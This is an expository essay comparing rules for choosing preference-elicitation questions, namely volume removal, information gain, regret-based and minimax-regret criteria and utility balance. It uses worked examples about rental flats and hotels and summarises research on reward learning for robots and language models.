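# Choosing questions about preferences by regret and value of information rather than parameter uncertainty

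## Asking questions in order to choose well

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they prefer, usually so that someone or something else can choose well for them. Market researchers do it with surveys, and recommender systems do it with on-screen questions like "which of these two would you rather have?" Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) point out in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that elicitation matters more when software acts for people instead of only making suggestions. People will tolerate only so many questions, so a system needs a rule for choosing which to ask.

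### Two flats

Suppose a system recommends rental flats to a user who works in the city centre. Flat A costs €1,500 a month and is 40 minutes from her office. Flat B costs €1,800 and is 20 minutes away. (These are ordinary figures for a city like Munich. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) uses 1,561 rental listings there, with a mean rent of about €1,754 and a mean trip to the centre of about 28 minutes.) The system has these facts about the flats but doesn't know how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute.

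A *utility function* is a rule that gives each option a number for how good it is by a person's own preferences. A very simple one for flats would be:

u(flat) = −rent − w × minutes

Here w is the number of euros a month she would pay to take one minute off the trip. The scores are negative, but only the differences between them matter. The weight w is a *parameter*, one of the unknown numbers that determine a person's utility function. If her w is 5, flat A scores −1,700 and flat B −1,900, so A is better for her by €200 a month. If her w is 25, the scores are −2,500 and −2,300, so B is better by €200. The difference in true utility between two options is the *utility gap*. For A over B it is 300 − 20w, which is zero when w is 15.

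Real utility functions have more parameters than this, and people can differ even in the sign of a parameter. Eichelbeck and colleagues tested their system on simulated home-seekers, some of whom followed fixed profiles. The budget-conscious profile had a weight of −0.50 on price and −0.10 on distance from the centre. The urban commuter had no weight on total price and −0.30 on distance. The noise-averse profile had a weight of +0.10 on distance, because that person prefers to live farther from the centre.

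A *query* is a question the system asks the user, here mostly "which of these flats do you prefer?" The system starts with a belief about w, meaning a probability for each value w might have. Suppose past tenants came in two types, w = 5 and w = 25, in equal numbers, so each value starts at 50%. The system revises these probabilities after each answer. Eventually it stops asking and recommends a flat based on what it has learned.

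All of this assumes that she already has a true utility function before anyone asks about it. Viappiani and Boutilier call that assumption a methodological convenience and grant that people often construct their preferences while they are deciding. The worry seems fair in the case of flats, since many people have never put a price on a minute of commuting until someone asks them to.

### How people answer

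To learn from an answer, the system also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the person's true utility function. Three response models are common.

In the noiseless model, she always names the option with the higher utility. In the constant-error model, she names the worse option with some fixed probability, say 10%, and it makes no difference whether the worse option is slightly worse or dreadful. The logistic model (many authors call it the Bradley-Terry model) ties her mistakes to the size of the gap:

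P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ · gap))

The gap here is u(A) − u(B), and γ (gamma) measures how closely her answers follow it. If γ is zero, she picks at random. As γ grows without limit, her answers approach those of the noiseless user, except that she still picks at random when the gap is exactly zero. For values of γ in between, she is nearly always right when the gap is big and quite often wrong when it is small. Viappiani and Boutilier note that she errs about 27% of the time when the gap is 1/γ, and less than 1% of the time when it is 5/γ. If γ is 0.01 per euro, those gaps are €100 and €500. The gap between flats A and B is €200, so she names the better flat 88% of the time.

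A value of γ is meaningful only relative to the units of utility. Measuring rent in cents instead of dollars makes γ a hundred times smaller for the same person. The notation also varies. The formula above multiplies utility by γ, but *GUIDE* (2026), which presents a system that learns a user's preferences from several kinds of question, divides utility by a "temperature" of 0.5, which is equivalent to a γ of 2.

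A person's *answer reliability* is the probability that her answer matches her true preference, where she has one. In the logistic model, it depends only on the gap. If the gap is €200, reliability is 88% whether she is comparing two flats in the same building or a studio by the station with a cottage by the lake, although most people would find the second pair much harder to compare.

The response model is the system's guess about how people answer, and it can be wrong. In Eichelbeck and colleagues' experiments, half the simulated users answered by the logistic formula, and the other half were a language model playing a persona. The system interpreted everyone's answers with a third model, an S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution and resembles the logistic curve.

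Given a response model, the system can revise its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each w by the probability of the observed answer under that w, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose she says she prefers flat A. Under the noiseless model, w is then certainly 5. The probability that w is 5 rises from 50% to 90% under the constant-error model with 10% mistakes, and to 88% under the logistic model with γ = 0.01. The system would recommend A in all three cases, but with different degrees of confidence.

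If the system asks the same question again and gets the same answer, the logistic model raises the probability to 98%, because it treats the second answer as independent evidence. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that, once her utility function is fixed, her answer to one query is independent of her answer to another. Someone who misjudged the commute the first time may well misjudge it the same way a minute later, so 98% is probably too high.

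### Why nobody asks for the whole utility function

There are usually too many possible questions to ask them all. Comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 judgments, as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) note in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, and the 1,561 Munich listings make more than 1.2 million pairs. A utility function with parameters helps a lot, because an answer about two flats gives information about w and therefore about every other flat. But a realistic function has many parameters, and each takes several questions to estimate. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) observe in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* that users may lack both the patience and the ability to supply all this information. In user studies by Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, people did not want to spend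 extra effort where it seemed unnecessary.

The better reason for not asking everything is that the system doesn't need all the answers. Choosing between flats A and B only requires knowing whether w is above or below 15. Users with w values of 18 and 28 should get the same flat, so a question that tells them apart doesn't change the recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues note that a system can also skip questions about options that are unavailable or already certain to lose. They add that improving a nearly optimal choice to the optimal one may take more effort than it is worth.

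They also tested this on a simulated car-rental problem whose utility function had 150 parameters. At the start, the best available recommendation could fall short of the ideal car by about 18% of its utility in the worst case. After 80 questions, each asking whether a parameter was above a certain value, that worst-case shortfall was under 2% on average. The system came close to guaranteeing a good choice with about one yes-or-no question for every two parameters, which is far too few to determine the parameters themselves. However, 80 questions is far more than most people will answer about a rental car, and the simulated users never made a mistake, so the result is limited evidence of how real customers would fare.

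When the number of questions is closer to what people might tolerate, a system gets only a rough idea of the user's preferences. Eichelbeck and colleagues allowed 25 comparisons per simulated user, on top of a short interview. On listings from Madrid, their best version then ordered 61% of pairs of homes as the user would have, while guessing gets about half right. A system limited to so few questions will not know most of what its user wants, and the rule for choosing questions determines which preferences remain unknown.

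### Three meanings of "near tie"

Much of the argument about rules for choosing questions depends on close comparisons. When the true utility gap between two alternatives is small, it may take many questions to certify the winner, although choosing either would lose little utility. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek make this common point about alternatives that are "almost tied", but people use such phrases for at least three different situations, and the point doesn't hold in all of them.

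The simplest case is two options that are almost identical. Flat C is a street away from flat A, costs €1,510, and is 39 minutes from the office. The gap for A over C is 10 − w, so A is better by €5 a month if her w is 5, and C is better by €15 if it is 25. Choosing the wrong flat would leave her at most €15 a month worse off, and the system can work that out from the listings without asking her. Under the noiseless model, her answer would still reveal which type she is, because she prefers C only if her w is above 10. On the logistic model with γ = 0.01, she says "A" 51% of the time if her w is 5 and 46% of the time if it is 25, so the system learns almost nothing from her answer. Whether a trivial comparison is informative therefore depends on what the system assumes about people's mistakes.

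Options can also differ a great deal but have advantages that cancel out for a particular user. If the user choosing between flats A and B has a w of 15, the €300 she would save on rent is worth exactly as much to her as the 20 minutes she would lose. Her utility gap is zero, so she would lose nothing if the system chose for her by tossing a coin. No one could tell this from the listings, because it depends on her preferences, and the next user might find the same choice easy. She might also find the question unpleasant, since she gives up something real either way.

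The third situation is a *tie in expectation*. The user's w is equally likely to be 5 or 25, so the average gap between A and B is half of +€200 plus half of −€200, which is zero. The system has no reason to favour either flat on the information it has, yet one of them is better for her by €200 a month, or €2,400 over a year's lease. This isn't a near tie, a term best kept for pairs whose true gap is small.

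The same two flats can fall into any of several combinations, depending on who the user is and what the system believes about her:

| Flats | Her true w | System's belief about w | Average gap under that belief | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5 | 5 or 25, equally likely | €5 in favour of C | €5 in favour of A |
| A and B | 15 | 5, 15 or 25, equally likely | zero | zero |
| A and B | 15 | 5 (90%) or 15 (10%) | €180 in favour of A | zero |
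| A and B | 25 | 5 or 25, equally likely | zero | €200 in favour of B |

In the third row, the system estimates with confidence that A is clearly better, but the two options are about equally good for this user. In the last row, the system estimates an average gap near zero, yet she would lose €200 a month by ending up in the wrong flat. A system that skipped every comparison with an average gap near zero, on the assumption that a wrong choice would lose her little, would skip that one.

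Her own report doesn't always distinguish the cases either. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a user who is nearly indifferent may say "I don't know", and that the system can then record the two utilities as close together. That works well for the second row. But she might also say it because she has no idea how to weigh a shorter commute against €300, and then recording the utilities as close would be a mistake. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a user study of different ways to ask for opinions, treats indifference and incompleteness (having no settled preference between the options) as separate kinds of answer. It also found that how often people report a tie depends partly on the interface, since they expressed indifference significantly more often in one of its list-based interfaces than when they compared two options at a time.

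### What should a question be for?

Current systems use different criteria to choose questions. *GUIDE* ranks candidate questions by expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about the user. *Decisive* (Jain, Mulay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks trade-off questions for what the answers reveal about the final decision. Viappiani and Boutilier had already focused on the decision rather than reducing uncertainty "for its own sake". They score questions by regret (the utility lost by taking the recommended option instead of the best one) or by the expected value of information (how much better the chosen option should be if the system gets the answer before choosing). Vendrov and colleagues similarly argue that often only a small part of what a system could learn about someone affects what it should recommend. They also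 warn that comparing complete items with many attributes can burden the user, and this burden remains even when the answer matters a lot to the decision.

Should a system choose a question based on what the answer would reveal about the person, or on how it would affect the choice? Does either rule lead the system to ask questions that people cannot answer well?

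## Choosing questions to reduce uncertainty

A system that chooses questions for what they reveal about a person needs to score how informative an answer would be. Much of the work on such scores comes from robotics. Roboticists call the utility function a *reward function* and usually ask people to compare *trajectories* (complete movements of a robot or a car), but the same formulas work for comparing flats.

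### Volume removal

One popular score is *volume removal*. After each answer, the system applies Bayes' rule but skips the final rescaling. The probabilities now add up to less than one, and the missing amount is the volume removed. If the user says "A", what remains is P(A), the probability the system gave that answer beforehand, so the volume removed is 1 − P(A). Averaging over both possible answers gives:

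expected volume removed = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

The score reaches its maximum of one half when the system considers both answers equally likely. Good players of twenty questions similarly try to split the remaining possibilities in half.

Unlike the answers in twenty questions, though, a person's answer can be unpredictable because she hardly has a preference, and not only because the system doesn't know it. Volume removal gives the same score in both cases. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, took this to its limit with a short proof. Suppose a system shows someone K copies of the same trajectory. She picks each copy with probability 1/K whatever her utility function is, so the expected volume removed is 1 − 1/K, and no question with K options can score higher. The best possible question by this measure is therefore one that teaches the system nothing. (The printed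 proof squares the answer probabilities before averaging over utility functions, which isn't quite the formula above, but identical options come out on top either way.)

Volume removal still worked reasonably well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search algorithms, which tend to stop at a question that scores better than similar ones, without reaching one whose options are identical.

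Even when the options differ, the difference may be too small for a person to notice. In the paper's main example, a household robot has to learn how fast someone would like it to reach for a plate. Her ideal speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because her answer would split the range in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. If she likes a speed better the closer it is to her ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 m/s would also split the range at 5 m/s, and someone whose ideal is 3 m/s would find it easy. Volume removal gives the robot no reason to choose this easier question, because both questions split the range equally.

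### Information gain

*Information gain* does supply a reason. It uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a 90–10 gamble about 0.47 bits, and a certainty zero. Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the system's belief about the parameters after an answer. Bıyık and colleagues rewrite it in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

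information gain = system's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

The system's uncertainty is the entropy of the answer given the system's current beliefs, and it is high when the system can't predict what the person will say. The person's own uncertainty is the entropy that would remain if the system had her exact utility function, averaged over all the utility functions she might have. It comes entirely from the response model, and it is high when she could give either answer. A question therefore scores well if the system can't predict the answer but the person could easily give it.

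We return to flats A and B, with w equally likely to be 5 or 25 and γ = 0.01. The system expects each answer half the time, so its uncertainty about her answer is one bit. Whichever type she is, she names the better flat for her 88% of the time, so knowing w would still leave 0.527 bits of uncertainty about her answer. The information gain is the difference, 0.473 bits. The table compares this question with three others. Flat C is the near-copy of A, and flat D is the same as A except that it costs €1,900.

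| Question | Expected volume removed | System's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| A or C | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| A or an identical flat | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| A or D | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the top three questions the same score to three decimal places. Information gain scores "A or B?", where the options tie in expectation, far higher than the questions that compare near-copies. It also doesn't favor a question just because it is easy. "A or D?" is the easiest question in the table, but everyone prefers the cheaper flat, so the answer gives no information about w.

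### Trying both scores on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks: controlling a simple mathematical system, driving a car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They drew 100 random sets of true weights and generated the simulated users' answers from a response model. In all four tasks, the system learned the weights faster with information gain, whether or not users could also answer "about equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially to the early questions. The test favoured information gain because the users' answers came from the same kind of response model that the system assumed.

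The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each score, in random order and without knowing which score had chosen each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish, and the difference from information gain was statistically significant for driving and tossing.

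At the end of those two tasks, participants watched a trajectory for each set of questions, based on what the system had learned from it, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain. This preference matters more than the ease ratings, because easy questions are little use if the system learns less from them. However, the studies were small, and participants had ranked the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users might do worse.

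The same paper includes a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty in bits, for example for the time it takes to answer, and the system stops once no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. It is hard to say how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, particularly when some of the bits gained make no difference to what the robot does.

The paper also claimed a guarantee that picking the best next question each time gets close to the best possible sequence of questions. A longer follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that information gain has no such guarantee. The guarantee would require each question to have diminishing returns whatever the person had answered so far, but an answer sometimes makes a later question more useful.

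### When information gain still leads to close calls

Volume removal can fairly be criticised for producing hard questions, but the criticism mostly doesn't apply to information gain if the response model is right, because the information gain score already subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues recognise that the method works only as well as its model of the person.

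In the flats example, the choice between A and C has the same information gain as the choice between A and B. Each gives 0.531 bits under the constant-error model with 10% mistakes and a full bit under the noiseless model. Under either model, the system could also ask about 4.9 versus 5.1 m/s.

Close calls also appear late in the process, even with the right model. Say the system has narrowed w down to 14 or 16, each equally likely. Of the four questions in the table, "A or B" still has the highest information gain, although it is now only 0.007 bits. The better flat is better by €20 a month, and she would name it only 55% of the time. If the system chooses questions only by information gain and there is no penalty for asking, it will keep asking. This would help explain why, in the simulations, information gain reduced mistakes most at the start.

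### Utility balance in surveys

Market researchers sometimes choose close comparisons on purpose. They often estimate a whole population's preferences from surveys in which people choose between products, and they want accurate estimates from as few respondents as possible. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that a researcher with a rough idea of people's preferences can make a survey more efficient by balancing the options in each question in utility, so that people are about equally likely to choose each one. Across five survey designs, balancing reduced the number of respondents needed for a given level of error by 10% to 50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the researcher's initial idea was badly wrong.

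This sounds like the opposite of asking easy questions, but the logistic model shows how the two fit together. When two flats differ in rent and commute, the precision that one answer adds to an estimate of w is proportional to:

P(A) × P(B) × (difference in minutes)²

For a user whose w is 15, flats A and B are perfectly balanced, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. If B cost €2,100 instead, she would choose A 95% of the time, and the figure would fall to 18, so balance helps. But A and C are almost perfectly balanced too, and their figure is only 0.25, because their commutes differ by a single minute. Balanced questions are informative when large differences between the options cancel out, not when the options are nearly the same. Huber and Zwerina weigh balance against other design principles, including "minimal overlap", which means that the options in a question should share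 as few features as possible. That principle works against pairs like A and C.

The calculated savings depend on people answering balanced questions as consistently as the model predicts. If a survey full of close choices makes people tired or careless, the researcher will need more respondents than planned.

### Uncertainty about what to do

Reducing uncertainty about the parameters can waste questions even when all of them are easy to answer. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and walls block some paths. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends on whether she prefers the apple or the corn. A system that tries to learn all her tastes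 asks about all four foods, but asking about the apple and the corn is enough to choose the route.

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation, and its *return* is the total reward it earns. Lindner and colleagues' method draws several possible reward functions from the system's current belief and works out a good policy for each, which gives a short list of policies that could plausibly be best. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

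They rejected the aim of reducing uncertainty about which policy is best, because it would require tracking a probability for every possible policy, which is rarely feasible. It would also waste questions when the leading policies have similar returns. For example, for the user whose w is 14 or 16, each flat is equally likely to be the better one, so the uncertainty about the best option is one bit, the maximum for two flats, even though only €20 a month depends on the answer.

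In one set of experiments, two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of their behaviour. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings.

| How the system chose questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, "ant" robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

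Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward function did no better than choosing them at random. It spread the questions over the entire corridor, including parts that didn't matter for improving the policy. The new method found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a driving task, the new method only slightly outperformed ordinary information gain. Across eight standard control tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. It also needs much more computing because it repeatedly works out new policies. A run with the swimming robot took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

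Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shed some light on when the choice of target matters. In their experiments, the system picks a starting square in a grid and an expert demonstrates what to do from there. One of their rules maximises information gain about the reward function. Another maximises information gain about the regret of the system's current policy, which it sorts into three classes for each possible action: none, small and too large. (Because "none" and "small" are separate classes, this rule still gives some credit for telling near ties apart.)

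When every run began in one of two squares, a regret rule that gave more weight to frequently visited squares did much better than the reward rule and reached zero regret by the 50th question. Without the weighting, it did about as well as the reward rule. When runs could begin anywhere on the grid, the regret and reward rules gave similar results. That makes sense, because learning the whole reward function isn't wasteful if any part of it might be needed. The gain seems to come mainly from knowing which situations the system will face.

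Bajgar and colleagues also encountered a problem similar to the identical-options problem. Under an earlier rule, the learner requests a demonstration wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict. One of their grids had a jail square with no way out, where every action is equally bad, so the expert acts at random. Under the earlier rule, the learner requested a demonstration in the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either information-gain rule, it found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

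Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalises to other environments, which matters when the designer can't yet list the choices the system will have to make. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree, such as ranking a chosen set of trajectories similarly. The system then asks the question that it expects will most increase the agreement between two reward functions drawn at random from its belief. Once all the plausible reward functions agree by that definition, the system has no reason to ask more questions, even if it is still unsure about the parameters.

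Ellis and colleagues tested this in three simulations where the system asked questions in one setting and used what it learned in another. The first used artificial data with 15 features. In the second, the system learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about one model of robot arm, then applied what it learned to a different arm. In the third, it learned what counts as good writing from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, then judged comments from a philosophy forum. The simulated users gave the right answer about 95% of the time. The new method did better in all three than choosing questions by information gain about the parameters, but they scored it by the same definitions of agreement that it was built to maximise.

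So the results depend a good deal on how the designer defines agreement between reward functions. If two reward functions count as agreeing only when they rank every pair of options the same way, near ties matter again.

### The case for asking about near ties

Some designers do want every pair in the right order. Companies that train language models often collect people's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores new responses. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a collection, with as few human judgments as possible.

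Their argument starts from confidence intervals. Suppose the system estimates the utility gap of one pair as 2 ± 1.5 and that of another as 0.1 ± 0.5. The first estimate is much less precise, but its whole interval lies above zero, which is enough to tell which response people prefer. The second interval includes zero, so that pair still needs more judgments. Many existing methods choose pairs only by the width of the interval and would wrongly choose the first pair.

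A pair is settled once the margin of error is smaller than the gap. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so a gap one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many answers to settle. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the questions among the pairs so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of:

uncertainty about the gap / size of the true gap

Because the gap is in the denominator, pairs with small gaps get more of the questions. The true gaps are unknown, so the system works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the gaps, sets aside the pairs it has settled, and focuses its questions on the rest.

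In a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one gap is ε and all the others are 1, an existing method needs on the order of d/ε² answers. A simpler "greedy" version of Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the existing method needs 10,000 answers and the greedy version needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The greedy version always asks about the pair for which the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap is largest, so it favors wide intervals as well as small estimated gaps. A pair with an estimated gap of zero and a wide interval scores highest, even though its true gap may be large. As the intervals shrink, more and more of the remaining questions are about pairs whose true gap is small.

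On a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, the greedy version predicted preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random choice, over 50 runs. The resulting reward models also tended to pick better responses out of eight, as judged by two other AI models, though some of those differences were within the margin of error. In a separate test on artificial data, Zhao and Jun compared their full method with always asking about the nearest tie, the pair with the smallest estimated gap. Asking only about near ties did far worse than every other method, because it spent its questions on hard pairs that were all informative about the same thing and left many easy pairs unsettled. The argument for including near ties therefore doesn't justify asking about them exclusively.

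Zhao and Jun also object to judging a reward model by regret. If a model correctly identifies the best of three responses to a prompt, its regret is zero even if it gets the order of the other two wrong. They argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the responses. This is a good point when the system will use the ranking again. If someone else rents the best flat, the user needs to know which is second best. Training a language model also involves scoring many responses that are not the best possible.

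Zhao and Jun's goal counts every reversed pair as one mistake, whether the gap between the options is €5 or €200, so the system may ask most of its questions about pairs where a mistake matters least. The goal also requires that no two options are exactly tied, because no number of answers could settle the order of a tied pair. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

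### Random choice as a rival

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that careful selection rarely had a clear advantage over random selection in training language models, where developers need thousands of comparisons. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by online direct preference optimization, in which the model produces several responses to each prompt, another AI model judges which of two is better, and the model being trained learns directly from that judgment. The researchers compared pairs chosen at random with pairs chosen by a rule that first picks the prompts where the model is most uncertain.

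When GPT-5 was the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the model trained on selected pairs. Results varied with other models and judges, and selection gave no consistent advantage. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. Selection helped most where training was unstable. With one safety-focused judge, the small model Gemma-2B lost almost 10 percentage points on general tests after training on random pairs, and practically nothing after training on selected ones.

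This doesn't refute Zhao and Jun. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested first picks prompts, then takes the pairs with the *largest* estimated gaps, so it avoids near ties. They tried no other selection rule, and no people answered the questions.

Selection also has to be worth the computing time. Each round took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. That delay might be acceptable when an expert's judgment is expensive, but it matters if someone is waiting. In one of the robot studies by Bıyık and colleagues, the system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait.

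## Choosing questions to reduce regret

A system can also choose questions based on how much the user could lose by following its current recommendation. It calculates the largest possible loss, then looks for a question whose answer should reduce it, ignoring uncertainty that can't cause the user any loss.

### Worst-case regret

A system can't calculate regret without knowing the user's utility function, so Boutilier and colleagues use the worst case. Let W be the set of weights that are still possible, given everything she has said so far. The *pairwise regret* of option x against option y is the most she could lose by getting x instead of y:

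R(x, y) = max over w in W of [u(y, w) − u(x, w)]

The *maximum regret* of x is the most she could lose by getting x instead of any other available option:

MR(x) = max over y of R(x, y)

*Minimax regret* is the lowest maximum regret that any option offers:

MMR = min over x of MR(x)

The system recommends the option that achieves this minimum. This is like playing against an adversary who sees the recommendation and then picks the utility function and the alternative that make the recommendation look worst.

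Suppose a booking site scores three hotels out of 10 for location and comfort. Hotel A is central but uncomfortable and scores (10, 0). Hotel B is comfortable but remote and scores (0, 10). Hotel C scores (6, 6). A guest's utility is w × location + (1 − w) × comfort, and the site has no information about w except that it is between 0 and 1.

| Recommended hotel | Most she could lose against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
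|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 10 | – | 6 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |

If the site recommends A and she cares only about comfort, she gets 0 when she could have had 10. Hotel C is never more than 4 worse than the best hotel, so the site recommends C, even though C is best only for guests whose w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Doing without probabilities

The formulas contain no probabilities. W is the set of weights that are still possible, and each answer removes some of them. Boutilier and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because it is hard to choose a sensible probability distribution over the utility functions of a large group of users and much easier to set upper and lower limits on each parameter. The guarantee also holds whatever the probabilities are. If her regret from choosing hotel C can't be more than 4, her expected regret can't be more than 4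 either.

Some users seem to want that kind of guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues mention that clients who used automated elicitation for procurement objected to even a small chance of leaving money on the table and wanted a firm limit on the amount.

The drawback of minimax regret is that it is too cautious. If the site knew that 99% of guests had a w of 1, it would do better to recommend A. But under minimax regret it would recommend C as long as a w of 0 was possible, so nearly every guest would lose 4.

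Another well-known oddity of the rule is that adding an option can change the recommendation even when the system doesn't recommend the new option. Suppose the only hotels are C and a new one, E, which scores (9, 4). E has a maximum regret of 2 and C has 3, so the site recommends E. If hotel B then joins the site, E's maximum regret rises to 6, because a guest who cares only about comfort would get 4 instead of 10. C's rises only to 4, so the site switches to C. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced minimax regret, couldn't give it a "categorical" defence.

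Another cautious rule is *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst-case utility. With hotels A, B and C, it also recommends C, which guarantees a utility of 6. But it gives the site no reason to ask anything, because no comparison among the three hotels can raise that guarantee. Even a guest who prefers A to C might have a w of 0.6, which would make A worth only 6 to her. Minimax regret does give the site a reason to ask, because it measures how much utility she could lose by getting C instead of the best hotel for her.

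### The best next question

Let's compare two questions the site could ask, assuming that guests always name the hotel they prefer.

| Question | Her answer | Possible values of w | New recommendation | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "C or A?" | C | 0 to 0.6 | B | 2 |
| "C or A?" | A | 0.6 to 1 | A | 0 |
| "A or B?" | A | 0.5 to 1 | A | 1 |
| "A or B?" | B | 0 to 0.5 | B | 1 |

The first row looks strange because the site recommends B just after the guest has said that she prefers C to A. The site does this because w could still be 0, in which case her regret from choosing C would be 4, while her regret from B can't exceed 2, though I suspect few guests would find this reassuring.

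Asking "C or A?" leaves a worst-case regret of 2, and asking "A or B?" leaves 1, so a site that looks one question ahead will ask "A or B?" That question reduces worst-case regret the most, but a guest whose w is exactly 0.5 has no preference between the two hotels, because both are worth 5 to her.

The question also makes her own result worse by 1. Before it, the site would have recommended C, her best option, which is worth 6 to her. Now the site recommends a hotel worth 5 to her, whichever hotel she names, even though the guarantee has improved from 4 to 1.

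Ties like hers are hard to rule out. A comparison can help only if some possible weights favour one option and others favour the other. If w can take any value in between, the two options are equally good at some value of w, and a real person may have that value.

The rule can even pick a comparison between near-copies. A hotel next door to A might have scores of (9.9, 0.1). Guests prefer A to its neighbour if their w is above 0.5, so "A or its neighbour?" divides the guests exactly as "A or B?" does and also leaves a worst-case regret of 1. But the two neighbours' utilities differ by at most 0.1 for any guest, so hardly anyone could tell them apart. Information gain has the same problem under the noiseless model. Scoring a question by the regret that remains after the answer doesn't prevent it, because the score doesn't depend on how hard the question is to answer.

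### Looking more than one question ahead

Two questions are enough to find the best hotel for any guest. If the site starts with "A or B?", it always needs a second question to compare the winner with C. If it starts with "C or A?", it can stop when the guest picks A, which 40% of guests would do if w were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. So starting with "A or B?" gives a better worst case after one question but takes more questions on average.

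It does even worse on a printed form, where the second question can't depend on the first answer. The best pair is then "A or C?" and "B or C?", which together identify each person's best hotel. The best single question, "A or B?", isn't in that pair.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) studies how to choose questions like this all at once or one at a time. Its motivating example is the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which has to decide who gets scarce housing. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials can say which of two allocation policies they prefer but find it very hard to spell out all their priorities.

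Vayanos and colleagues choose the questions that give the best guarantee on either regret or utility. The best questions for regret differ from the best questions for utility. Their method allows for limited errors in the answers, and it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic data. However, the optimisation problem grows exponentially with the number of questions, which limits how many can be planned in advance.

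### Current solution and halve largest gap

A simpler approach is the *current-solution* strategy. The system asks the user to compare the option it would recommend now with the adversary's best reply, which is the alternative that could beat that option by the most. For the hotels, it would ask "C or A?" or "C or B?", since A and B could each beat C by 4. It would never ask about A and the hotel next door while another pair had a larger possible loss.

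If the user prefers the recommended option, her answer rules out the utility function that the adversary picked. If she prefers the alternative, the worst case might not improve at all, although the system usually learns something useful. (Viappiani and Boutilier prove a related result: under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about.)

Boutilier and colleagues proposed this strategy for comparisons, but they tested a version that uses questions about whether an individual parameter is above the midpoint of its remaining range. Few people can answer such questions directly, so the system can rephrase them as gambles. For example, it can ask whether the user would rather have a particular car for certain, or a 50% chance of the best car and a 50% chance of the worst.

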